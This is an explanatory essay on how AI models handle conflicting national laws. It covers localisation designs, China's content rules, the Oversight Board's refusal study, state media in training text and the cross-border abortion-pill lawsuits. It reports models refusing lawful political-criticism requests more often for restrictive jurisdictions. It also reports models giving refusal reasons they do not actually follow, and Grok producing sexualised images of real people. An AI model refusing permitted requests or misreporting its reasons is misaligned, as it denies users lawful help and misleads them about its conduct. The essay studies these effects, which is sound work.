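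Suppose a chain of clinics operates in Illinois, where abortion is legal, and in Texas, which bans it. A model that followed the stricter law everywhere would refuse to book abortions in Illinois, and one with no local rules would book them in Texas. A restriction that applied only in Texas would avoid both mistakes, as long as the system could tell which clinic was asking. Separately trained versions for each state could also avoid them, but the developer would have to train and test both.

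Suppose 1,000 people ask a model the same question, 100 of them in a country that bans the answer and 900 in a country that allows it. A model that follows the strictest rule everywhere refuses everyone, including the 900 whose requests are lawful. A model with a shared core and no local rules answers everyone, including the 100 whose country bans the answer. Using a variant for each country depends on knowing where the user is. If the location is wrong for 5% of users in each country, the variants answer 5 unlawful requests and refuse 45 lawful ones.

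The last column uses a loss of 8 for an unlawful answer and 2 for a needless refusal, as in the earlier comparison of bans and repeals.

| Design | Unlawful requests answered | Lawful requests refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | 0 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Common core, no local rules | 100 | 0 | 800 |
| Local restrictions or national versions, 5% location error | 5 | 45 | 130 |

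With a location error of *e*, the variants lose 2,600*e*, so they do better than a core with no local rules if *e* is below about 31%. The error is normally much lower than that, unless the user is hiding which country they are in.

The strictest rule does badly here because most of the requests are lawful and refusing them adds to the loss. If each needless refusal added less than about 0.05 instead of 2, the strictest rule would have the lowest loss. The strictest rule also does worse as the developer enters more markets. If 50 countries each banned a different 1% of requests, the model would refuse half of all requests, although only 1% would be unlawful for any given user.

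### What companies and governments do now

#### OpenAI's localisation policy

OpenAI has chosen a common core with local restrictions for ChatGPT. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, which OpenAI published on 6 February 2026, sets out the policy and argues that few countries can build a frontier model and that most want to adapt an existing one. The Model Spec's red lines apply to every deployment, including those OpenAI builds with governments. In products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".

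If a law requires ChatGPT to leave out information, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it adds. OpenAI was trying out localisation with students in Estonia, using a version of ChatGPT that follows local curricula and teaching methods.

OpenAI's policy allows omissions but not falsehoods. Suppose a country bans publishing the death toll of a past massacre. In that country, ChatGPT could leave the number out and say so, but it could not give a lower one. This distinction is harder to maintain when a law bans one side of an argument, because an answer may be unbalanced even if every sentence in it is true. A notice about the omission would warn the user, but it would not restore the balance OpenAI promises.

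#### A version for the United Arab Emirates

On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the AI company G42 on a ChatGPT fine-tuned for the UAE. OpenAI officials told him that the UAE government would use it. Unnamed sources said it would suit the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The details were not final. OpenAI would keep offering the general version of ChatGPT in the country, which would show a notice when Emirati law prohibited an answer.

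OpenAI would break its promise about facts if the consumer version followed a political line. The promise may not cover a version made for a government, because OpenAI limited it to products it offers directly to consumers. The red lines, which rule out mass surveillance and manipulation, would still apply, but a chatbot could be fairly flattering about a ruling family without crossing them.

#### Grok's geographic blocking

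In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and on 14 January 2026 the company announced restrictions.

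Storey reports in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that the announcement combined a global restriction with a local one. For all users, the Grok account would stop editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. The company would also geoblock, or switch off by location, the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". AP instead described the limit on editing as applying where such edits were illegal, so it was hard to tell how far each restriction reached.

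xAI did not say which jurisdictions it meant, according to Sunday Times' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images in private until the Wednesday of the announcement, and that by Thursday it seemed to have stopped in at least some places.

A block that applies wherever something is illegal depends on current law, so somebody has to keep the list of places up to date, which is difficult. In the United Kingdom, for example, it was already illegal to share intimate images without consent, but the government had only just announced that it would ban generating them. Read strictly, xAI's promise might not have covered British users until the new law applied. The EU's ban on making such images, which started to apply on 2 December, should have removed this doubt for 27 countries.

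The regulators have been slower than the company. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published an update on its Grok investigation on 14 October (Ofcom, 2026), and Vergnolle wrote in early December that the European Commission's case was still open.

#### China's content rules

China has in effect chosen separate national versions. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and its rules on generative AI took effect that August. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that Article 4 of the rules requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data and retrain models to prevent illegal content. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before release. During an enforcement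 campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the Llama and GPT models refused more than 3% of the time.

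Some answers were worse than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who knew nothing about Liu would have no reason to suspect that a restriction had affected the answer.

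Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that the rules caused these differences, though they found some signs that they did. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so poorer technology is unlikely to be the main explanation. ChatGLM may have refused least of the Chinese models because it came out before the rules took effect, but its academic origins could also explain this.

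The results also show a disadvantage of building national rules into a model's weights. Chinese models refused somewhat less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models. An English speaker abroad who uses one of these models will therefore probably get many of the same refusals.

### When a restriction reaches users elsewhere

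Spillover occurs when one jurisdiction's legal restriction affects answers given to users in another. Applying the strictest rule everywhere causes this deliberately. Under the other designs, spillover is a fault, and the Oversight Board's July 2026 study suggests that models from several US companies already have it.

#### The Oversight Board's study

In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI seven types of request about ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The requests had four targets in each jurisdiction: a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government in general. The Board sent each request five times, for a total of 14,000,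 of which 476 failed for technical reasons.

The requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. Most of the servers were in the United States, so neither the user nor the computers were in a restrictive jurisdiction. The Board turned off the cloud providers' content filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly, because it wanted to test the underlying models instead of finished chatbots. Automatic classifiers sorted the responses into refusals and compliance, with a flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal. The classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

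Two of the seven requests asked for political criticism, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The rates varied widely between models, as the results for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
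|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump every time, but never one against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Llama 4 Maverick, from an American company, had a slightly larger gap than DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese one, so a model can behave this way even if its developer isn't subject to a restrictive law. Two models refused nothing, so the gap is avoidable. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests in each group, which is unhelpful but isn't evidence of spillover.

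The Board's appendix reports a logistic regression that allows for such differences. It has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{1-P(\text{refuse})}=\alpha+\beta R+u_{\text{model}}+u_{\text{jurisdiction}}+u_{\text{target}}$$

where *R* is 1 for a restrictive jurisdiction and 0 for a permissive one. The *u* terms allow some models, jurisdictions and targets to attract more refusals than others. The estimate of β was 2.16, which means that the odds of refusal were 8.63 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. A model that refused 10% of requests about permissive jurisdictions would, on this estimate, refuse about 49% of those about restrictive ones. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.75 to 27.10, so the direction is clear but the size is very uncertain, probably because there were only ten jurisdictions to compare.

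Refusal rates for the other five types of request did not differ significantly. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion of a government 41% of the time in both groups, and refused more than 90% of requests to justify violence or depict it in satire.

When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of these answers about restrictive governments, compared with 12% for permissive ones, so many of the answers may have been warnings to the user more than support for the government. The DeepSeek models were an exception on China. Whenever they answered the question about protesting against Chinese authorities, they said there was no good reason to.

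#### What could explain the refusals

The cause of these differences is unknown because the Oversight Board could observe only the models' outputs. It lists training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible influences, and suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences and post-training the more consistent ones. Suzor, a Board member who led the research, writes in the summary *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by developers could account for many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

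Asking the models why they refused doesn't help, because their stated reasons are unreliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, its reply cited a rule against targeting any political figure in any country. But it wrote flyers against Trump, so it didn't follow such a rule in practice. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king. That reason is more plausible, but a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its refusal.

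Law alone doesn't explain some of the results. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Turkey enforces its speech laws, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against its president. The models may be reacting to how politically sensitive a subject seems, which often but not always coincides with restrictive law.

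The flyer request is also hard to interpret because it began by stating that there was a protest in the jurisdiction concerned. A model that receives a request through a developer's interface normally gets only the text, not the user's internet address, so it could reasonably have treated the user as someone in Bangkok or Riyadh whom a flyer would put in danger. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China, but its flyer request didn't test that situation. The limerick request is better evidence of spillover because it didn't place the user anywhere. Models generally refused limericks less often than flyers, so the headline figure of 34% probably overstates how often a restriction affects users who are clearly abroad.

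Training a model to respect the law that currently applies could itself cause spillover if the model has no reliable information about the user's location. If a request mentions only Thailand, for example, the model may apply Thai law by default. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Board's tests. A developer could reduce the risk by telling the model where the user is and training it not to assume that a country mentioned in a request is the one whose law applies.

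#### State influence on training text

A government can also influence a common core before the developer has written any rules. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports matches to text scripted or selected by the Chinese state in CulturaX, a large public collection of training data. The matches appeared in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites wouldn't remove most of this material.

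Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests they had seen such text in training.

To test whether this kind of text changes a model's answers, the researchers further pre-trained Llama 2, an older open model, on state-scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, had a weaker effect. A model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

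Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the result was close to chance. With an AI judge, the figure was higher for the more capable GPT-4o (84.0%) than for GPT-3.5 (72.6%). Both models are now old, but Waight and colleagues have repeated several of the studies with newer ones.

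The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and nobody can be sure of the cause without access to the commercial training data. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. The experiment with Llama 2 is the strongest evidence that state media can have this effect, though it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial product.

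Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings of general outcomes stayed much the same across languages. The two results are compatible if language matters mainly for questions about particular governments. A developer that checks only general preferences could therefore miss differences between languages on those questions.

This study can't easily explain the Oversight Board's results, because the Board asked everything in English and mostly measured refusals, while Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were. But both studies suggest that a core with no written local rules may still be subject to local influence. That influence follows language instead of location, so a Chinese speaker in Sydney may get a more favourable account of Beijing than an English-speaking neighbour using the same model.

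### Arguments for and against the designs

#### Equal treatment

The simplest argument for one global target is that people should get the same answer wherever they live. Students in Dubai and Dublin have an equal interest in accurate information. Variants also make it harder for people in different countries to check what they have been told, since two users can ask the same question and get different answers without knowing it.

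People already live under different laws, so a model that treats them all the same will mislead some of them about what they can lawfully do. Equal treatment can also be bad for everyone. If the model applied the strictest rule everywhere, Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy would restrict Australians as much as Thais. The argument for equal treatment is strongest for questions of fact, and OpenAI's policy reflects this by letting localisation restrict an answer but not make it false.

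#### Local self-government

One argument for having models follow the law is that elected legislatures should set the rules for their own citizens. This also supports building variants, since it implies that a company in San Francisco should not set one rule for everyone. Applying the strictest jurisdiction's rule everywhere is the hardest design to defend on this ground, because it lets one legislature restrict people who can't vote in its elections. A single set of core values with no local rules also conflicts with this argument, because it lets the developer override every legislature.

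A difficulty with local variants is that many governments are not accountable to the people they govern. Adapting a model to Estonia's school curriculum is very different from making it repeat a monarchy's political line, even if both count as localisation. A human-rights limit can separate some of these cases, and it also helps to ask who benefits from a restriction. A rule that protects private individuals from fake sexual images deserves more deference than one that protects a ruler from criticism.

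#### Cost

A single target takes less work to maintain. Suppose a developer operates in 50 jurisdictions and each changes one relevant rule a year. With a common core and local filters, the developer makes 50 filter updates a year, at 35 days each on the earlier invented figures. With national versions, it makes 50 training updates at 200 days each. It also has to rebuild every national version for each new base model, so two releases a year would add 100 rounds of training and testing.

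According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts its models to local markets through post-training because retraining them from the start would cost too much. This makes a national version affordable, but each version still has to be tested separately, and smaller countries may have to wait longer for updates. A local filter is cheap but can misapply the law, as the error rates of existing filters show. For most legal restrictions, a filter still seems better because the developer can correct it without changing the model that everyone else uses.

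Applying one rule everywhere can also be sensible when compliance has few downsides. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, although the requirement comes from EU law, and users outside the EU lose very little as a result.

#### Evasion

Users can get around a local restriction with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Storey says this could defeat Grok's geographic blocking. Albergotti adds that users can trick models into ignoring restrictions, or switch to an open model that runs on their own computer. National versions don't solve the VPN problem, since a user who can hide their location can also reach another country's version.

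Evasion makes variants less effective, but they are still useful. In the example with 1,000 requests, suppose 40 of the 100 people in the banning country use a VPN and the system places 5% of the other 60 in the wrong country. It then answers 43 unlawful requests instead of 5, and the total loss rises from 130 to 434, still well below the 800 for a core with no local rules. The law may not require perfection. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, for example, X has to take "proactive, proportionate steps", according to a lawyer quoted in the Sunday Times.

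A more serious objection applies to laws that protect people other than the user. Suppose someone in a country with no ban asks Grok for a sexualised image of a woman in London and posts it on X. Even if the block works perfectly, it doesn't apply to him, so it doesn't protect her. A restriction based on the user's location can control what people in one country see or make, but it can't stop people elsewhere from harming them. For images like these, refusing everywhere is the better design and has almost no downside.

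#### Censorship

Critics of variants can fairly argue that once a company can restrict answers by country, governments will ask it to do so. Offering only one version gives a company a simple reason to refuse, which it loses once a local filter shows that it can comply. Each new request then looks like a small addition to an existing list of restrictions.

Refusing to comply with a local restriction may leave users with less than complying would. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok entirely, and China blocks ChatGPT. If a government would otherwise ban a whole service, a filter that withholds a few answers may preserve most of what people use it for. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies have used geoblocking as a less restrictive way to comply with bad laws, because the content stays available elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument for a narrow restriction, but it gets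 weaker as the list of banned topics grows. A chatbot that can't discuss any opposition party may be worse than no chatbot if people assume its answers are complete.

Transparency can help users and journalists notice when the list is growing. The Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government demands, and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which jurisdiction it comes from. OpenAI's policy already commits the company to notices in ChatGPT, but not to publishing the demands themselves. An outsider could therefore see that an answer was incomplete but might not learn whether the government had asked for the omission or OpenAI had made it as a precaution.

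Companies also have to report on the right products. X published three annual risk reports on its service under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

#### Spillover

Spillover is the strongest argument against putting local restrictions in a model's weights. Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example all want a satirical poem about the banning country's leader. If training on that country's rule raised refusals among the other 900 by 20 percentage points, the size of the average gap in the Board's study, the model would refuse another 180 lawful requests, four times the 45 refused because of location errors.

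The weights of a national version stay out of other countries only as long as the developer keeps the versions separate. They can reach other countries when they are public, as DeepSeek's are, or when a business builds an international product on a national model. When the Board tested DeepSeek on cloud services based mainly in the United States, the model still gave the favourable answers about China.

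Keeping restrictions out of the weights makes them easier to withdraw if a legislature repeals them. It also avoids adding to the influence already in the training text, though it doesn't remove that influence. For most laws, then, the best choice is a common core with narrow local restrictions outside the weights and a notice whenever a restriction changes an answer. National versions are more useful for language and education than for legal bans.

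A developer can test whether a restriction meant for one country also affects users in others. Before adding a restriction for Thailand, it could send the model 900 lawful requests about Thai politics, each identified as coming from a user in Australia, and record how many the model refuses. It would then add the restriction and send the same requests again. If refusals rose from 2% to 5%, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer should narrow the restriction or correct how it identifies users' locations before releasing the update.

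## Requests that fall under two conflicting laws

A local restriction works when each request falls under one jurisdiction's law. In the clinic chain example, a booking in Illinois falls under Illinois law and a booking in Texas under Texas law. But a pregnant woman in Houston might ask an AI agent run by a Chicago company to arrange abortion pills from a doctor in New York. Texas bans supplying the pills to her, while New York protects doctors who supply them. Even if the company knows where everyone is, it may not know which law applies.

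Conflict of laws is the body of rules that determines which jurisdiction's law governs a matter connected to more than one. These rules mostly guide judges, who have months to decide and can hear both sides, while an AI agent has to respond within seconds.

### Differences and true conflicts

Two laws merely differ if one is stricter than the other, because obeying the stricter one satisfies both. They truly conflict if one requires what the other forbids. If *A*₁ is the set of responses that the first law allows and *A*₂ the set that the second allows, there is a true conflict when the sets have nothing in common:

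$$A_1 \cap A_2 = \varnothing$$

A model facing two conflicting laws usually has options besides helping and refusing, so it helps to list them all. For example, if one law bans stating the death toll of a massacre and another forbids leaving out facts without telling the user, the model can comply with both by omitting the number and telling the user that it has done so.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar test in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). London reinsurers accused of restricting the American insurance market argued that British law permitted their conduct. The Court found no conflict, because British law did not require anything that American law prohibited. Justice Scalia dissented because he thought a court has to choose between two laws whenever they would lead to different results, even if a company could obey both.

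Under the majority's test, the two states' laws differ over the Houston request but don't conflict. New York allows doctors to send pills but doesn't require anyone to order them, so an agent that declines breaks neither state's law. Scalia's objection still has some force. If every agent declined, Texas law would in effect determine what a New York doctor's patients could obtain through an agent, and New York's legislature passed its law to prevent that kind of result.

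Jurisdiction variants of a model work when each user is subject to one law, but they may not help when two laws cover the same request. Suppose a Texas court orders the agent's developer, a California company, to hand over the Houston woman's conversation. AB 1242, a 2022 California statute, forbids California companies that provide electronic communication services from handing over records under another state's order that serves to enforce an abortion ban. If an AI service counts as an electronic communication service, the developer will break one state's law whether or not it hands over the conversation, regardless of which state's variant of the model the woman used.

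### Texas's pill law and the shield laws

The Texas Legislature passed *Health and Safety Code, Chapter 171A* (2025) as House Bill 7 (HB 7). Since 4 December 2025, the law has banned people from prescribing abortion pills to anyone in Texas, and from sending, carrying or supplying them into, out of or within the state. State officials may not enforce it, but almost any private person can sue someone who breaks the ban or intends to. A successful claimant receives at least $100,000 for each violation. Claimants who are neither the woman nor a close relative of the unborn child keep $10,000 and hold the rest for a charity.

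More than 20 states have shield laws, which protect healthcare providers or patients from other states' investigations, extradition requests or fines, according to Delaware Public Media's *Texas drops suit against Delaware reproductive care provider* (2026). Under Texas's HB 7, a shield law is not a defence unless federal law or the Texas constitution compels the court to enforce it.

Some states also let providers sue the people who sued them, and HB 7 lets those people sue the provider again in Texas. If a New York court ordered a Texan to pay a doctor $80,000, the Texan could seek three times that amount from the doctor, or $240,000 before legal costs.

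Texas and New York have already reached opposite results in one case. A Texas judge ordered Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, to pay more than $100,000 for prescribing abortion pills to a patient near Dallas. MS NOW's *A legal battle over abortion between New York and Texas is escalating* reported that a New York county clerk refused to file the judgment in March 2025, citing the state's shield law.

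Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued two California doctors and a Delaware nurse practitioner over abortion pills in early 2026, then dropped the cases on 20 November after losing an election for the U.S. Senate. His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, has said he will not bring such suits against out-of-state doctors, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Paxton drops lawsuits against providers accused of illegally sending abortion pills*.

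An agent reading the news that week could easily have misjudged the law. Truthout's *Texas Drops Lawsuits Against Out-of-State Abortion Providers* reported that Paxton had sued the Californian doctors under HB 7. That seems to be a mistake, because the state can't enforce HB 7, and Fox 26 Houston describes the suits as based on Texas's near-total abortion ban. An agent that believed Truthout might wrongly conclude that Johnson's promise had made HB 7 harmless. The promise doesn't bind private claimants, and Truthout itself mentions a Galveston County man who is suing one of the doctors. Claimants have six years to sue, so pills sent in November 2026 could lead to a lawsuit as late as November 2032.

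An older Texas law, Senate Bill 8 of 2021, lets private people sue for at least $10,000 from anyone who "aids and abets" a prohibited abortion. The Texas Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to it without ruling on the merits, according to HPPR's *State Supreme Court dismisses case related to Texas Heartbeat Act* (2026). The dropped suits and the dismissed one therefore give developers little guidance on how far these laws reach.

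### Which connection should count

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a matter to a jurisdiction, such as where a person lives or where an act takes place. In the table, the Houston woman's agent uses a Californian developer's model, which runs on a server in Iowa.

| Connecting factor | Place | Consequence for the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Texas | Supplying the pills is unlawful | People travel, and some hide their location |
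| Server | Iowa | Iowa's limit of about six weeks might apply | It can change from one minute to the next |
| Developer | California | Californian law governs every user in the world | Users elsewhere have no vote there |
| Deployer | Illinois | Supplying the pills is lawful | A company can move to a state whose law it likes |
| Affected third party | Texas or New York | Depends on who counts as affected | People disagree about who that is |

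The server's location is the worst basis for choosing which law applies. A cloud provider may send a request to Iowa because its machines in Oregon are busy, and neither the woman nor the doctor would know. The developer's location is stable, but using it would apply one state's law to everyone who uses the model, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that people should live under laws they can vote on.

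The case for the deployer, the business that runs the agent, is stronger. It takes the customer's money, decides what the agent may do, and is easy to find and sue. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has resisted the idea that agents act with a will of their own. He suggested that liability belongs with the developers who instruct them, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. In the Houston case, the developer and the deployer are different companies in different states, so his remark doesn't settle which of them should count.

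A developer can't use the affected third party as a neutral factor for choosing the law, though it may seem the fairest one, because deciding who that party is means taking a position on abortion. Texas's legislature wrote HB 7 to protect unborn children, and treating them as the third party favors Texas law. A New Yorker might answer that the third party is the doctor, since the agent's order exposes her to a lawsuit.

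Kolt and colleagues suggest using established conflict-of-laws principles to choose the jurisdiction. But courts in different states apply different principles, and legislatures can replace them. HB 7 requires Texas courts to apply Texas law as far as the state and federal constitutions allow. It also voids any contract term that selects another state's law for these lawsuits, so the deployer can't settle the conflict in its terms of service. A New York court would start from New York's shield law instead.

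There may be no single answer to which law applies until it is known which court will hear the case. This is a deeper problem for a law-reference target than out-of-date information, because it would remain even if the model had both statutes and understood them perfectly. HB 7 allows a defendant to argue that liability would exceed constitutional limits on Texas's power outside its borders. MS NOW expected the dispute to reach the U.S. Supreme Court, which could clarify those limits.

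### Giving information and taking action

The woman's request is easier to handle if the agent divides it into steps. The agent could explain Texas and New York law, describe how telemedicine prescribing works, name prescribers, fill in a prescriber's form, pay, and track the parcel.

HB 7 exempts speech that the First Amendment protects, so the agent can explain the two laws with little legal risk. Naming a New York prescriber is probably protected too, but a claimant might argue that it counts as aiding an abortion under the 2021 law. The risk rises when the agent fills in the form and pays.

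Truthout's *Texas Woman Sues Anti-Abortion Group Under Law It Helped to Pass* (2026) notes that HB 7 doesn't explicitly ban ordering abortion pills. A lawsuit from October 2026 may test whether that matters. A woman using the name Maria Puerto sued four anti-abortion activists, one of whom had posted about ordering pills undercover. Her lawyer relies on the law's ban on transporting the drugs within Texas.

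The statute also exempts what a pregnant woman does to end her own pregnancy. The agent's order might count as her own conduct if the agent is only her tool, but the Chicago company might be liable if the agent is a service it provides. HB 7 also exempts search engines, internet providers, and ride and delivery platforms, but it doesn't mention AI. A chatbot built into a search engine might therefore be exempt while the same model in a separate app is not.

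The company has a strong financial reason to decline in any case. If it earned $5 on each order, one award of $100,000 would cancel out the income from 20,000 orders. It may decide the business isn't worth the risk even if it doesn't think that Texas law should govern or that it would probably lose. Companies will therefore tend to follow the strictest law that carries large private damages, even though nobody deliberately chose that outcome.

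O'Keefe and colleagues would allow agents more discretion than that. They think a law-following agent should sometimes be able to take an action it thinks may be illegal, and they are unsure which laws such agents should follow outside a core of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law. Their proposal counts against refusing whenever any state might object, though it doesn't settle the Houston request.

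A reasonable compromise is for the agent to give the woman all the information, take her to the prescriber's own page and let her place the order. This takes her a few more minutes, but the statute exempts her conduct when she orders for herself. It works less well for someone who needs help with the form, for example because of a disability or because she doesn't read English.

### Court rulings on the reach of national law

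Courts have dealt with similar problems on websites since 2000. That year a Paris court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its US site. Experts advised the court that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of users in France from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked users their nationality. The court treated this as good enough. Yahoo then banned most such items for everyone and asked the American courts to declare the French orders unenforceable. A federal appeals court ended that case in 2006 without deciding whether the First Amendment blocked the orders.

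In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice also limited a legal requirement to EU territory. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain results that appear when someone searches for their name. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such results worldwide. The Court held that EU law requires a search engine to remove the results from its versions for all member states and to discourage users in the EU from getting around the removal, but does not require it to remove them worldwide. It added that national authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

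Two other rulings did allow worldwide orders. In *Google v Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove a company's websites from search results everywhere, because the company was selling products based on Equustek's trade secrets. The court said Google could apply to change the order if it could show that obeying would break another country's law. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block the order's enforcement in the United States. In 2018 a British Columbia judge still refused to change the order, because American law allowed Google to list the websites but didn't require it to. On this approach, a company might escape a worldwide order if obeying it would break another country's law, but not merely because the two countries' laws differ.

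*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) began with a Facebook comment that insulted an Austrian politician. The Court of Justice held that EU law on online services doesn't stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove the comment, identical copies and equivalent statements worldwide, within the limits of international law. A statement counts as equivalent only if it is so close to the original that automated tools can find it without Facebook making its own assessment.

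#### Whether the rulings carry over to language models

Restricting content by location should be easier for a chatbot than it was for Yahoo, because a model writes each answer for one user, while an auction page is visible to everyone unless someone blocks it. A court that accepted Yahoo's imperfect filter would have little reason to require a model's developer to refuse a request worldwide.

Removal orders are hard to apply to AI models. The Canadian order covered particular websites and the Austrian case concerned a particular comment, but a model has no stored copy of an insult for its developer to delete, and it may word the insult differently every time. To stop a model from insulting the politician, the developer would need a filter that assesses the meaning of each new sentence, and the Court didn't want to require that sort of assessment from Facebook.

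However, the Court was applying rules that protect companies hosting other people's words. A model's developer supplies the system that writes the words, so the developer may not have that protection and could face broader orders than Facebook did. HB 7 leaves a similar gap in the United States. It bars lawsuits that conflict with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, but a model's own answer isn't a user's post. When a model searches the web and lists what it finds, it is acting more like Google's search engine, so the two search-engine rulings are a better guide.

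*Google v CNIL* also depended on Google being able to show different results in different countries. A developer can likewise apply a filter on a person's name in some countries and not others. But if a court ordered the developer to remove the information from the model's weights, the change would affect every user of that model, so a national ruling would have worldwide effect even if the court had not intended it.

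### American objections to foreign rules

A developer that responds to conflicting laws by applying the strictest rule everywhere may now get into trouble in the United States. On 21 August 2025, Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen technology companies as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, according to *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025). The letter, published by the FTC, concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

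Ferguson argued that Americans don't expect a company to censor them to please a foreign government, so a company that does this may be deceiving them, especially if it doesn't prominently disclose the reason. He added that applying a foreign country's legal requirements to people outside that country might be unfair in itself. He was also concerned that companies would simplify compliance by adopting "uniform policies across jurisdictions". In a press release, the FTC named the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act among the laws at issue.

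The letter was about online services in general. In July 2026 the agency addressed AI in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal open for comment until the end of that month. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have told users, directly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask, so a company that secretly steers answers towards some other objective misleads them. The FTC also argues that wanting to comply with state law does not excuse this.

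Ordinary mistakes by a model don't count as steering, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing its model's objectives. The disclosure has to be prominent, because the FTC doubts that a line "buried in terms of service" would change what users expect.

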